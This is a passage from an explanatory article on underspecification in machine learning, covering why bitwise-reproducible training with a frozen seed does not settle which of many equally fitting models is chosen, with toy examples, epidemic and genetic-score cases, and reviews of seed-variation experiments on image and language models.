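Low error does limit disagreement on the old cameras. Since one of two disagreeing models must be wrong, they can't disagree more often than their errors add up to. Marx and colleagues write the bound as

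$$\text{disagreement} \le 2\,\hat{R}(f_0) + \epsilon$$

where $\hat{R}(f_0)$ is the measured error of the reference model. At 5% error and a tolerance of 1%, two models can disagree on at most 11% of the photographs. The same bound applies at the new clinic, but only with the models' error rates there, which nobody has measured. If those turn out to be 50%, the two models may disagree about every patient.

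A small lead on the held-out test may also be weak evidence that one model is better. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) examines medical-imaging papers that claim one model beats another. It adds variation between seeds to an existing estimate of how often such claims are false, which increases the lead a paper must show for its claim to be credible.

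### When the data reward the wrong rule

A model can also learn a false rule from its training data, as with the mark on the photographs of diseased eyes. D'Amour and colleagues give the example of a skin-lesion classifier that relied on ink doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things the photographs don't show, such as the patient's history, so the ink carries information about the label, and the model with the lowest risk on those photographs has to use it. In deployment, the model is meant to help with the diagnosis before anyone has drawn a mark, so the rule fails.

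D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure. A classifier that ignored the ink would score worse on the held-out photographs, so the near-optimal set excludes it if the tolerance is small enough, and sibling models share the defect. In the two-colour-channel example, by contrast, the near-optimal set contains both weights that suit the new camera and weights that don't, and the data allow training to return either.

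The two failures need different fixes. To stop a classifier using the ink, the team must change the data or the objective and accept a lower score on the old held-out test. Fixing the colour-channel problem does not lower held-out accuracy, because one of the tied models already does well on both cameras. The team needs an extra requirement to select that model, such as high accuracy on labelled photographs from the new camera.

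Comparing siblings can also show a mixture of the two. If twenty models lose between 4 and 16 points of accuracy on the new camera, they share at least part of the loss, perhaps because the new pictures are harder or because the models learned a bad rule from the old data. The spread comes from underspecification. Agreement among the twenty is weaker evidence than disagreement, because the training procedure may lead every run to the same member of $\mathcal{F}^*$ even though the data allow others.

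### One growth rate, two epidemics

D'Amour and colleagues also use a model of an epidemic, which is small enough to work through with numbers. The standard model, called SIR, divides a population into shares that are susceptible ($s$), infected ($i$) and recovered. Infected people pass on the disease at a transmission rate $\beta$ and stay infectious for $D$ days on average (in this example $D$ is a duration and not the dataset):

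$$\frac{ds}{dt} = -\beta i s, \qquad \frac{di}{dt} = \beta i s - \frac{i}{D}$$

Early on, almost everyone is susceptible, so $s \approx 1$ and the infected share grows exponentially at the rate $\beta - 1/D$. The two unknowns, $\beta$ and $D$, affect the early curve only through this difference. The later course depends on the reproduction number $R = \beta D$, the average number of people one case infects when everybody is susceptible. Clum (2020) points out in *Parameter estimation in the SIR model from early infections* that the difference between the rates $\beta$ and $1/D$ does not determine their ratio, which is $R$.

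The peak follows from the equations. Infections stop rising when $\beta s = 1/D$, that is, when $s = 1/R$. By then a share $(\ln R)/R$ of the population has recovered, and subtracting both from 1 leaves the infected:

$$i_{\text{peak}} = 1 - \frac{1 + \ln R}{R}$$

*A retrospective assessment of forecasting the peak of the SARS-CoV-2 Omicron BA.1* (Keeling and Dyson, 2024) derives a more general formula that allows for people who are initially immune. The table applies the simple formula to two invented diseases in a city of 10 million, each starting with 10 infected people.

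| | Long infection | Short infection |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission rate $\beta$ | 0.3 per day | 0.7 per day |
| Duration $D$ | 10 days | 2 days |
| Early growth rate $\beta - 1/D$ | 0.2 per day | 0.2 per day |
| Infected on day 30 | about 4,030 | about 4,014 |
| Reproduction number $R$ | 3 | 1.4 |
| Infected at the peak | 30% | 4.5% |

The two curves differ by 16 people a month into the outbreak and by about two and a half million at their peaks. The first thirty days correspond to the training distribution, and the peak is outside it.

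The two growth rates are exactly equal, since 0.3 − 1/10 and 0.7 − 1/2 are both 0.2. Even with deterministic hardware and unlimited precision, the early curve would not determine whether the infection was long or short, so a program fitting that curve would return whichever pair its search happened to reach.

With perfect counts, an epidemiologist could use the difference of 16 people. In *Limits of epidemic prediction using SIR models*, Melikechi, Young and colleagues (2021) explain that noise-free observations determine both parameters. But real counts vary by chance, and a count near 4,000 usually has a standard deviation of about 63, four times the difference. A more exact computer doesn't reduce this noise because it is in the data. Counting new infections as well as current ones can help. New infections per day are $\beta i s$, so an authority that knew both counts could divide new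 infections by current infections to estimate $\beta$, if it detected the same share of each.

Melikechi and colleagues simulated an epidemic with a true reproduction number of 3 in a population of 10 million, added heavy random error to the daily counts, and fitted the model. They did this 1,000 times. The fitted parameter pairs lay close to a line along which the growth rate is constant, and the estimated reproduction number ranged from 1.88 to 5.01, even though the data ran to about the peak, by which time more than half the population had caught the disease.

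More data of the same kind resolves only some of these ties. When Keeling and Dyson fitted hospital admissions from a simulated outbreak that peaked on day 50, data up to day 40 reliably determined only the growth rate. Later data narrowed the estimate of the infectious period, but could never separate the share of people susceptible at the start from the share of infections that lead to hospital, because only their product affects admissions. This doesn't matter to a planner estimating how many beds the peak will need, but each tied model gives a different estimate of how many people caught the disease.

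### Two random draws with the same risk

The epidemic model has two parameters, and a neural network may have billions. To find out whether ties of this sort survive at scale, D'Amour and colleagues analysed a random-feature model, a simplified network with one hidden layer:

$$f(x) = \tau \cdot \sigma(Wx)$$

The software draws the first layer's weights, the matrix $W$, at random and never changes them. The function $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinearity. Training adjusts only the output weights $\tau$, so it is a form of regression. Two models with different draws of $W$ differ only in their seed.

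The analysis builds on a theorem by Mei and Montanari and describes the limit in which the numbers of inputs, features and training examples all grow together. In that limit, both sibling models have the same risk on the training distribution, so no held-out test could rank them. Their errors are nearly unrelated, although two models that both predict well must largely agree in their predictions because both track the truth. D'Amour and colleagues then construct a shift in the inputs targeting the first sibling's random weights. The shift raises that sibling's error about threefold and barely affects the other. By symmetry, another shift could do the reverse.

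The theorem concerns real numbers, so rounding and thread timing play no part in it. It doesn't establish how often such shifts occur. The shift in the analysis is designed to hurt one particular model, unlike a camera manufacturer's choice of filter. The theorem does show that no increase in network size or data can guarantee that models with equal held-out performance behave the same everywhere.

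### A thousand genetic risk scores

The last of the small models, a polygenic risk score, uses real data and a naturally occurring shift. The score predicts a medical outcome from many variants, which are places in DNA where people commonly differ. It usually multiplies each variant by a weight and adds the results. Variants close together on a chromosome tend to be inherited together, so within one population several neighbours may predict the outcome almost equally well, as the two colour channels did on the old cameras. In a population with a different ancestry, those neighbours may occur together less often, and a score that relied on a neighbour instead of the variant that affects the outcome will lose accuracy.

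D'Amour and colleagues grouped the relevant variants into 129 clusters. The purpose of a risk score doesn't determine which variant should represent each cluster. They picked one at random from each and fitted a linear score to data from British participants, repeating this to produce 1,000 scores. They then compared how well each score performed on held-out British participants and on non-British participants.

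The rank correlation between the scores' performance among British participants and their performance among the others was 0.135. This measure is 1 if the scores rank in the same order in both groups and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. At 0.135, a score's rank among British participants accounts for less than 2% of the variation in its rank among the others.

On its own, a low rank correlation could also mean that all 1,000 scores were equally good in both groups and that their rankings differed only by chance. D'Amour and Heller report, however, that underspecification did influence how well the scores carried over to other patient populations. Once its 129 variants are chosen, each score comes from a linear regression that gives the same result every time it is run. A clinic choosing among the 1,000 scores for its non-British patients would still get almost no guidance from the British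 results, and would need outcome data from patients like its own.

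## Why exact repetition selects one model without ruling out the others

Like the genetic risk scores, a model with two weights and one training case can give the same result every time, even though the training case doesn't determine its predictions for other inputs. The model is small enough to train by hand.

### Three starts and three perfect fits

The model predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, like the retinal-spot model with two colour channels. Its only training case is the input (1, 1), for which the correct answer is 2. The loss is half the squared error, $\tfrac12(w_1+w_2-2)^2$. Because both inputs equal 1, both weights have the same gradient, $w_1+w_2-2$. With a step size of 1/2, a training step is

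$$w_1 \leftarrow w_1 - \tfrac12(w_1+w_2-2), \qquad w_2 \leftarrow w_2 - \tfrac12(w_1+w_2-2)$$

where both right-hand sides use the old weights. Starting from (0, 0), the model predicts 0, which is 2 too low, so each weight goes up by 1. The starts (1, −1) and (−1, 1) also predict 0, and their weights go up by the same amount.

| Start | Weights after one step | Prediction on (1, 1) | Prediction on (1, 0) |
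|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| (1, −1) | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| (−1, 1) | (0, 2) | 2 | 0 |

After that step, the error and gradient are both zero, so further training changes nothing. All three models fit the data perfectly but give three different answers for (1, 0).

Every number in the calculation is a small whole number or a half, which ordinary number formats store exactly, so nothing is rounded. The order of the additions and the use of fused arithmetic therefore can't change the result. A laptop, a phone and a GPU will all take the starting point (1, −1) to the weights (2, 0), bit for bit. This tiny pipeline is bitwise reproducible in the strict sense without special software.

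The start survives training because both weights always receive the same update. Their difference, $d = w_1 - w_2$, keeps its starting value however long training goes on and however many copies of the case (1, 1) the team adds. The final weights are $1 + d/2$ and $1 - d/2$, so the trained model predicts

$$f(x) = x_1 + x_2 + \frac{d}{2}\,(x_1 - x_2)$$

When the two inputs are equal, the last term is zero and all the models agree. Otherwise, the effect of the starting point is proportional to the gap between the inputs.

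If the software draws both starting weights from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the predictions on (1, 0) spread around 1 with a standard deviation of about 0.71. A narrower curve, with a standard deviation of 0.1, would cut that spread to 0.07. Teams usually pick the width of this curve to make training run smoothly, but here it also controls how much the predictions of sibling models differ. D'Amour and colleagues found the same effect when they fitted the epidemic model to early case counts. Changing only the starting guess for the duration of infection produced widely different forecasts, and the distribution from which they drew the guesses shaped the distribution of the forecasts.

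A team could avoid random starts by always setting both weights to zero at the start. For a linear model like this one, gradient descent from zero finds the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared weights, which is 2 for weights (1, 1) and 4 for each of the others. That may be a sensible default, but the training case gives no evidence for it, and if the true rule is $2x_1$, the model that started at zero is wrong about the input (1, 0). The random-feature models that D'Amour and colleagues analysed followed this smallest-weights rule whenever they had enough features to fit the data perfectly, but they were still vulnerable to tailored shifts.

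### Adding a second training case

Suppose the team adds the case (1, 0) with the correct answer 1. Zero error now requires $w_1 = 1$ as well as $w_1 + w_2 = 2$, and only the weights (1, 1) satisfy both. D'Amour and colleagues compare underspecification to a system of linear equations with fewer independent equations than unknowns. Here, the original equation alone leaves a line of solutions, and the second equation reduces that line to a point.

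Training now takes longer because the two cases change the weights differently. If the software adds the two losses and keeps the step size of 1/2, weights that start at (1, −1) move to (2, 0), then (1.5, 0), then (1.5, 0.25), and so on. After fifty steps, the weights from all three starts are within 0.0001 of (1, 1).

This better-specified problem is also harder to reproduce bit for bit. The exact weights need roughly one more binary digit at each step, and a 32-bit floating-point number holds 24. After about two dozen steps the computer has to round, and two chips with different rounding rules could finish with weights that differ in the last digit. The weight files would then not match, even though both models predict 1 for (1, 0) to several decimal places.

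Whether two cases are enough depends on the architecture. If the model has a third weight, multiplied by the product $x_1x_2$, the two cases require only $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 + w_3 = 1$. The prediction at (0, 1) is $w_2$, which can now be any number. A more flexible model needs more data, or some other requirement, to determine that prediction.

### Repeatable and specified are separate properties

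The example shows that neither property implies the other. In the table, a pipeline is repeatable if a rerun gives identical weights, and specified if the data, objective and architecture determine the prediction on (1, 0).

| | Specified | Not specified |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatable | Two training cases, a fixed start, and the same machine and order of arithmetic. Every run gives the same weights, and any other start would also have led to a prediction of about 1. | One training case and the start fixed at (1, −1). Every run gives (2, 0) and predicts 2, but the start (−1, 1) would have led to a prediction of 0. |
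| Not repeatable | Two training cases, a new random start each time, and fifty steps. The weights differ from about the fifth decimal place, and every run predicts 1.000. | One training case and a new random start each time. The predictions scatter around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.71. |

A fixed seed and deterministic mode make training exactly repeatable, but they don't reduce the number of different models that fit the data equally well. To do that, a team needs more informative data, a more restricted architecture or an additional requirement. The hospital only made its training repeatable, but it recorded in its log that it had resolved the underspecification.

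### What a reproducible build guarantees

Software engineers practiced bit-for-bit repetition long before Open-1B. In a build, a compiler translates source code, which people write, into a binary, which the computer runs. According to Reproducible Builds' *Definitions*, a build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, environment and instructions can recreate the specified files bit for bit. Engineers check this by comparing cryptographic hashes, which serve as fingerprints of the files. The same definition describes bitwise-reproducible training if we replace the source code with training data and training code, and the binary with a file of weights.

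A reproducible build lets a user confirm that a binary came from the published source. This is valuable because the programming language defines what each instruction does, so a reader can often work out from the source how the program will handle an input that nobody has tried. For example, a line that adds a delivery charge to a price will do so even for a price that no tester entered. If the charge is wrong, the reader can find the mistake in the source, and a faithful build will contain the same mistake.

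A matching weight file similarly confirms that the weights came from the declared data and settings. But a set of labelled photographs gives the right answers only for those photographs, and it has no equivalent of a language definition to determine the answers for others.

Running the training code with seed 17 determines an output for every possible photograph, but nobody chose that seed to get those outputs. A programmer, by contrast, writes the delivery-charge line because somebody wants that charge.

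Software can also be specified without being repeatable. GNU's *Reproducible Builds* describes a second build that differs from the first only in an embedded timestamp or the name of the person who built it. The difference is probably harmless, but confirming that can take real work, which is one reason to want matching files.

### C code and a frozen compiler

A model trained with a frozen seed resembles a program that relies on a gap in its language's rules. The C standard has such gaps by design. When behaviour is *unspecified*, a compiler may choose between two or more permitted options. When behaviour is *undefined*, the standard "imposes no requirements", as quoted in Svoboda's *Undefined Behavior in the C Programming Language*.

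Unspecified behaviour resembles the choice among tied models, any of which satisfies the training objective. Undefined behaviour resembles inputs that the training distribution never produces. Keaton (2018) points out in *Implicit Undefined Behavior in C* that behaviour is undefined even when the standard simply doesn't mention it, because the standard then imposes no requirements on it. Svoboda gives the example of dividing the most negative whole number by −1 and taking the remainder. The remainder is 0 in ordinary arithmetic, but the quotient is too large to store, and the 1999 C standard didn't address the case. The 2011 edition explicitly made it undefined.

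The LLVM Project Blog's *What Every C Programmer Should Know About Undefined Behavior #2/3* (2011) works through a function that can be compiled in two ways. In slightly altered form, it is:

```c
int unused = *p;       // read the number stored at address p
if (p == 0) return;    // stop if p is the null address
*p = 4;                // store 4 at address p
```

The null address points to no usable memory, and reading from it is undefined. A compiler improves code in a series of passes, and the order of two of them matters here. If the pass that deletes unused work runs first, it removes the read on the first line, and the check stays because nothing makes it redundant. If the pass that deletes redundant checks runs first, the read is still there. A valid program never reads from the null address, so this pass deletes the check as unnecessary, and the other pass later deletes the read.

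Both results are correct translations under the C standard, and both store 4 whenever the address is valid. If the address is null, the first returns and the second tries to write to it, which will probably crash the program. A company that freezes its compiler and settings gets the same binary every time. If its compiler happens to keep the check, the program handles null addresses safely in every build and test. The company can't count on that safety after a compiler upgrade, because the standard doesn't require it.

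Real compilers do differ in this way. In *A Differential Approach to Undefined Behavior Detection*, Wang, Zeldovich and colleagues (2015) gave six safety checks that depend on undefined behaviour to 12 C and C++ compilers and recorded which checks each one deleted. The language standards permit all of these deletions, but which ones occurred varied with the compiler, its version and its optimisation level. A 2001 release of the compiler gcc already deleted one check for numerical overflow, and later releases deleted more. Another compiler, clang, deleted a check that gcc kept.

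The same group built a tool that finds such code by comparison. It analyses a program once under the official rules of C and once under a more lenient version that many programmers mistakenly assume, then reports code that only the official rules allow a compiler to remove. Developers confirmed and fixed 161 bugs that it found. Wang and colleagues note that the tool compares only two interpretations and may miss bugs that appear under a third. Training sibling models and looking for disagreement works on the same principle and has the same weakness.

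Underspecification in training is harder to detect and avoid than undefined behaviour in C. The C standard includes a list of known undefined behaviours, and a programmer can often rewrite a line to avoid them. The standard and the platform fully specify the behaviour of a program that has none, although the LLVM Project Blog warns that there is no reliable way to prove that a large program is free of them. The hospital has no list of the photographs for which its data don't determine the answer. An invalid write also often reveals itself by crashing the program, whereas the hospital's network returns an ordinary-looking score for every photograph.

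### A frozen seed and the letter of the definition

D'Amour and colleagues published a narrower definition of underspecification, which concerns the models a pipeline can return. A reader might object that, taken literally, this definition doesn't cover the hospital's repaired pipeline, which can return only one model because its seed, software and chip are fixed. Deterministic training would then remove underspecification completely.

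Fixing the seed doesn't change the set of near-optimal models, because the definition of that set doesn't involve the seed. For example, when a model with two weights is trained on one case, a line of weight settings fits that case equally well. Fixing the starting weights at (1, −1) selects one point on the line, but the other points still fit equally well.

If underspecification is defined by what a pipeline can return, whether a pipeline is underspecified depends on what one holds fixed. D'Amour and colleagues hold the model specification and the training data constant and treat the seed as an arbitrary choice. If the seed counted as part of the specification, the term would no longer be useful, because every repeatable program would be fully specified, including one that returns (2, 0) for odd seeds and (0, 2) for even ones. Two hospitals with the same data and requirements could freeze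 seeds 17 and 18, each have a "fully specified" pipeline, and give the same patient opposite results.

A more useful test is whether any requirement would have ruled out the alternative. If nobody at the hospital would have objected to seed 18, the hospital left open whatever changes between seeds 17 and 18. Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, observes that there is no intuitive reason why one seed should be better than another. Requirements would leave many other settings open too. D'Amour and colleagues list the initialisation scheme, the optimiser, the batch size and the data representation, and conjecture that varying them in combination would reveal a far larger set of tied models than varying the seed did.

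The objection holds for the model the hospital deploys, which is a single function the team can test as thoroughly as it likes.

### Searching for a good seed

If some seeds give better models than others, a team could look for a good one and freeze it. Bethard recommends something close to this, treating the seed as a hyperparameter, a setting the team chooses before training, which "can and should be optimized" like the step size. He calls it risky to fix a single arbitrary seed for replicability, partly because the result will probably underestimate what the architecture can do. Of the 85 language-processing articles he reviewed, 24 had fixed a single seed this way.

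A team can search for a better step size gradually, because neighbouring step sizes usually give similar results. But the result from seed 17 doesn't help predict the result from seed 18, so the team can only try many seeds and keep the best one.

In *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard (2021) measured the range of results such a search can find. He trained a small image network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, with 10,000 seeds, training for about 30 seconds per seed. Accuracy averaged 90.02% and ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%. He also adapted three pretrained networks to ImageNet, a much larger image set, with 50 seeds each, and the best and worst seeds differed by 0.37 to 0.46 percentage points. He notes that gaps of this size are large enough for reviewers to treat as a real improvement.

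The winning seeds' scores look like what chance would produce. The standard deviation across the 10,000 CIFAR-10 runs was 0.23 points. That many draws from a bell curve of that width would typically span about 1.8 points, and Picard found a span of 1.82. For the first ImageNet network, the same calculation with 50 draws gives a span of 0.45 points, and the actual span was 0.44. Picard describes the extremes as highly unrepresentative of what the model usually does. He also infers that some seeds are intrinsically better than others, because the spread stayed constant once training had converged. A constant spread doesn't show that, since a seed that does well with one dataset might do badly after a few photographs are added.

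Picard acknowledges that his networks were well below the best accuracy of their time. He also scored them on ordinary validation images, so a search like his would not help the hospital much with the new camera.

The proposal can work if the team scores each seed on labelled photographs from the new camera. In the two-weight example, a team that tries all three starts and checks each model on (1, 0), where the right answer is 1, will keep the start (0, 0) and end with the weights (1, 1). But the check on (1, 0) ruled out the other models, just as the second training case did. Freezing the seed afterwards records which model passed, as saving its weight file would.

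The search narrows the choice only on inputs the test covers. With the third weight in the model, passing the check on (1, 0) does not constrain the answer for (0, 1). D'Amour and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models. They trained 100 models, differing only in their seeds, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and ran a set of stress tests on each. A model's score on one test, called HANS, was almost unrelated to its scores on the others, with rank correlations between about −0.1 and 0.2. Choosing the best seed for HANS would have been close to choosing at random for the other tests.

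A search can also overfit the stress test, because the winner may have been lucky on those photographs. Suppose that 100 siblings each classify about 80% of photographs from the new camera correctly, and the team scores them all on the same 300 pictures. Each score has a standard error of about 2.3 points. If the models' errors were independent, the best model would score about 86% on those pictures but only about 80% on 300 new ones. Real siblings make many of the same errors, so the inflation would be smaller.

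The search is more useful if the siblings really do differ. If their true accuracies varied around 80% with a standard deviation of 4 points, the winner would score about 92% and have a true accuracy of about 89%. The team would get a much better model than average but overrate it by three points. To find out which situation it is in, the team needs a second set of new-camera photographs that it keeps out of the search and uses once, on the winner.

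Teams may also search for seeds without meaning to. Picard argues that each small change to a model followed by retraining amounts to trying another seed, even if the change does nothing. An engineer who tries thirty harmless adjustments and keeps the version with the best stress-test score has in effect tried thirty seeds, and the log may record only the last one.

Averaging the predictions of many siblings avoids the need to pick one, and Bethard lists it among the safe uses of seeds. D'Amour and colleagues caution that the average isn't guaranteed to beat a carefully chosen member of the set on stress tests, since some members generalise poorly. If the models are trained on the single case (1, 1) from random starts centred on zero, their average prediction for (1, 0) approaches 1 as the number of models grows. This is correct if the true rule is $x_1 + x_2$, but if the true rule is $2x_1$,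 it is off by 1, and adding more siblings doesn't remove the error.

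## How much retrained models differ in experiments

In the two-weight model, changing the starting weights by a billionth changes the prediction by less than a billionth. In networks with hidden layers, however, a change in the last digit of one weight can grow during training until the finished model differs from the original about as much as a model trained from another seed does. A team that fixes its seed therefore can't assume that rounding errors are harmless in these networks.

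### One changed bit

In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Cecilia Summers and Michael Dinneen trained a 14-layer image network on CIFAR-10 with every source of variation switched off or fixed. The network classified 90.0% of the test pictures correctly. They then repeated the run with one weight in the first layer changed by the smallest amount the 32-bit format can express, for instance from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313.

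After one pass through the data, the two networks' accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points. The gap was 2.33 points after two passes and 10.42 after three. By the end of training the gap had closed again, and the second network scored 90.12%.

Networks with equal scores can still make different predictions. Summers and Dinneen trained 100 networks that each began with a different one-bit change, and pairs of them disagreed on an average of about 10.6% of the test pictures. The table compares this with other sources of variation, each tested with 100 runs in which everything else stayed fixed.

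| What differed between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Pictures on which two networks disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Order of the data | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Data augmentation | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| NVIDIA's cuDNN library left in its default mode | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All of these together | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| One bit of one weight | 0.21 | 10.6% |

Two networks that each misclassify 10% of the pictures can disagree on at most 20% of them. These networks disagreed on about half that many. Redrawing every initial weight had almost no more effect than changing a single bit.

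In two other networks, changing one bit also caused about as much disagreement as larger changes did. Copies of a small language model disagreed on 17.7% of their predictions after a one-bit change and on 17.3% when the initial weights differed. Copies of ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet disagreed on 20.6% after a one-bit change and on 20.7% when all sources of randomness varied. The effect was weaker on MNIST, an easy set of handwritten digits, where copies disagreed on 0.30% of the digits after a one-bit change and on 0.56% when all sources varied.

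Linear models were the exception. After a one-bit change, a linear classifier stayed close to the unchanged one throughout training and made identical test predictions at the end. Its loss surface is a single bowl, so gradient steps of a suitable size never push two nearby runs apart. Adding one hidden layer brought the instability back, because the surface then has many valleys and two nearby runs can end in different ones.

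### When two runs separate

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, investigated when in training this sensitivity is greatest. They trained a small residual network on CIFAR-10 up to a chosen step, copied it, slightly changed the weights of one copy and trained both to the end. Training was deterministic and used the same batches and augmented images for both copies, so any difference between the finished networks came from that change.

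One of their measures is the loss barrier. Take the finished weights $w$ and $w'$, walk along the straight line between them, and record how far the training loss rises above what the two ends would lead one to expect:

$$\text{barrier} = \max_{0<\alpha<1}\left[\,\ell(\alpha w + (1-\alpha)w') - \alpha\,\ell(w) - (1-\alpha)\,\ell(w')\,\right]$$

If both networks have a loss of 0.1 and the worst point between them has a loss of 0.9, the barrier is 0.8, and the networks lie in separate valleys.

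At the start of training, a disturbance one ten-thousandth the size of the initial weights produced large barriers, and changing a single weight was enough. The same disturbances produced much smaller barriers when applied 0.5% of the way through training. Halfway through, only a disturbance a tenth the size of the initial weights still had an effect. Rounding differences occur from the first step of an uncontrolled run, when the network is most sensitive to them.

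Two networks can have different weights and still compute the same function, because the neurons in a layer can be renumbered freely. Kwok and colleagues searched for a renumbering that would line up the two copies, but this did not lower the barriers between them. A better search might have found one that did, but they think this is unlikely and conclude that the copies had learned different functions. The "butterfly" in the paper's title is a loose comparison, because simple models of chaotic systems predict that errors grow exponentially, and the differences between the copies grew more slowly than that.

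Using a wider, shallower network made training more stable, and so did increasing the step size more slowly at the start. Combining the two helped further but did not remove the sensitivity. Networks that began from pretrained weights were orders of magnitude more stable than networks that began from random ones, though for some language models longer pretraining made later training less stable.

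Low barriers don't guarantee that two models behave alike. In the two-weight example, every point on the line between the weights (2, 0) and (0, 2) fits the training case perfectly, so the barrier is zero, yet the two models give different outputs for the input (1, 0). A barrier depends only on the training loss, so it can miss differences on other inputs.

This may partly explain why Summers and Dinneen found variation even when they introduced randomness late. They trained networks identically for the first 50 of 500 epochs, then let the runs differ, and the final accuracies varied nearly as much as when the runs differed from the start. They also added new randomness at every later step, whereas Kwok and colleagues disturbed each network once.

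Rounding noise, like a new seed, can therefore lead to another of the models that the same training pipeline can produce. The GPU library in the table did not change the seed, the data or the initial weights, yet its networks disagreed almost as often as networks trained from different seeds. The two effects aren't always equal, since Zhuang and colleagues generally found less disagreement from rounding and scheduling alone than from random draws. But an engineer who fixes the seed and leaves the arithmetic uncontrolled gets a different model from most reruns. Deterministic mode removes this variation, so reruns keep producing the same model as the first run.

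### Fifty image classifiers on damaged pictures

The experiments described so far compare retrained models on ordinary test images. D'Amour and colleagues also tested them on unusual images. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed. They also took BiT, a larger network pretrained on far more images, and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on ImageNet 30 times, starting from the same pretrained model each time.

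The stress tests used ImageNet pictures with artificial damage at the highest of several intensities, and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. The table gives the average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation across siblings in brackets.

| Test pictures | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
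| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The accuracy of the fifty retrained ResNet-50 models varied about 24 times as much on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones. If their scores on pixelated pictures followed a bell curve, the best and worst models would be roughly 11 percentage points apart. D'Amour and colleagues found only weak correlations between scores on ordinary and damaged pictures, and every confidence interval included zero, so accuracy on ordinary pictures would not have helped identify the best model on damaged ones. Scores on one kind of damage didn't predict scores on another either.

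Changing the brightness of the images had little effect on the spread among retrained models, so the effect of underspecification depends on how the input is changed. A team that tested its retrained models only on brighter images could wrongly conclude that the seed doesn't matter.

On ObjectNet, the accuracy of the ResNet-50 siblings varied by only 0.2 points, but two of them disagreed on 51% of the pictures, compared with 16% on ordinary ImageNet. Part of the increase comes from the choice of objects. ObjectNet shares 113 classes with ImageNet, and the siblings already disagreed on 24.5% of ordinary pictures of those classes, so that is the fairer baseline. The difficulty of the pictures also contributes, because each network gets about three quarters of them wrong and two networks can give different wrong answers for the same picture.

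D'Amour and colleagues tested whether the small spread in ObjectNet accuracy was larger than it would be if errors fell at random among the retrained models. Random errors would rarely produce a spread that large (p = 0.002), but they could easily produce the spread seen on ordinary ImageNet (p = 0.20). So some models really were better than others at classifying unusual photographs, but none was clearly better at ordinary ones.

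### Eye and skin photographs

In the retinal experiment that resembles the hospital's problem, D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned a network pretrained on ordinary pictures to detect diabetic eye disease. They did this ten times, changing only the random initialisation at the fine-tuning stage. The training photographs came from four types of camera, and the stress test used photographs from a fifth.

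The performance measure was AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen diseased eye above a randomly chosen healthy one. AUC varied more across the retrained models on the fifth camera than on the ordinary test set. Some extra variation would come from the smaller sample alone, since the fifth camera supplied 287 photographs and the ordinary test set had 3,712. A statistical test that allowed for the sample sizes still found a difference in variation (p = 0.007).

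Two of the ten models also differed in calibration, which is how well a model's scores match the real frequency of disease. If a calibrated model gives many patients a score of 0.3, about three in ten of them should have the disease. The two models had nearly the same calibration curve for each of the four familiar cameras. For the fifth camera the curves were markedly different, so a clinic that referred patients above a fixed score would have referred them at a different level of risk depending on which model it used.

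The skin experiment gave weaker evidence. Ten sibling models that classified skin conditions varied more within some skin types than overall. For most types, the groups were so small that chance could explain the extra variation. For type IV on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from light to dark skin, chance was a less likely explanation (p = 0.03), but D'Amour and colleagues call this analysis exploratory.

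### A hundred models that judge sentences

Language models showed larger differences. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned Google's language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 copies began with the same pretrained BERT but differed in the initial weights of the small classifier on top and in the order of the training examples.

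On ordinary held-out examples, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples. Of the 9,815 examples, all 100 copies got 6,526 right and all 100 got 526 wrong.

The stress test was HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to catch models that use shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. This often works on the ordinary examples, but it fails when the subject and object are swapped, since "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on these swapped pairs ranged from 0% to 66% across the copies, while guessing would have scored 50%.

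HANS has six main categories, and the copies were reasonably consistent on five. On the sixth, where the first sentence contains all the words of the second but doesn't imply it, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%. Depending on the seed, someone who fine-tuned only one copy might have reported that BERT can't learn the role of word order, or that it partly can. McCoy and colleagues suggest that accuracy varies because the loss surface has many minima that a flexible network is equally likely to reach.

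*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites work by Juneja and colleagues, who sorted the 100 models by the barriers between them. The models that did relatively well on the word-overlap pairs lay in a different valley from those that treated a sentence as a bag of words. Unlike in the two-weight example, the barriers on ordinary data distinguished the models that would fail the stress test.

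D'Amour and colleagues also pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times per task. One task was to score how similar two sentences are. The models' scores correlated with human judgements at 0.87 to 0.90, so they were almost equally good at the task, but they differed in how strongly they associated occupations with gender. The correlation between a model's associations and the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. On a second task, identifying whom a pronoun refers to, accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.5% while this correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. For both tasks, models fine-tuned from the same pretraining run resembled one another more than chance would explain.

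### Stable scores from language models

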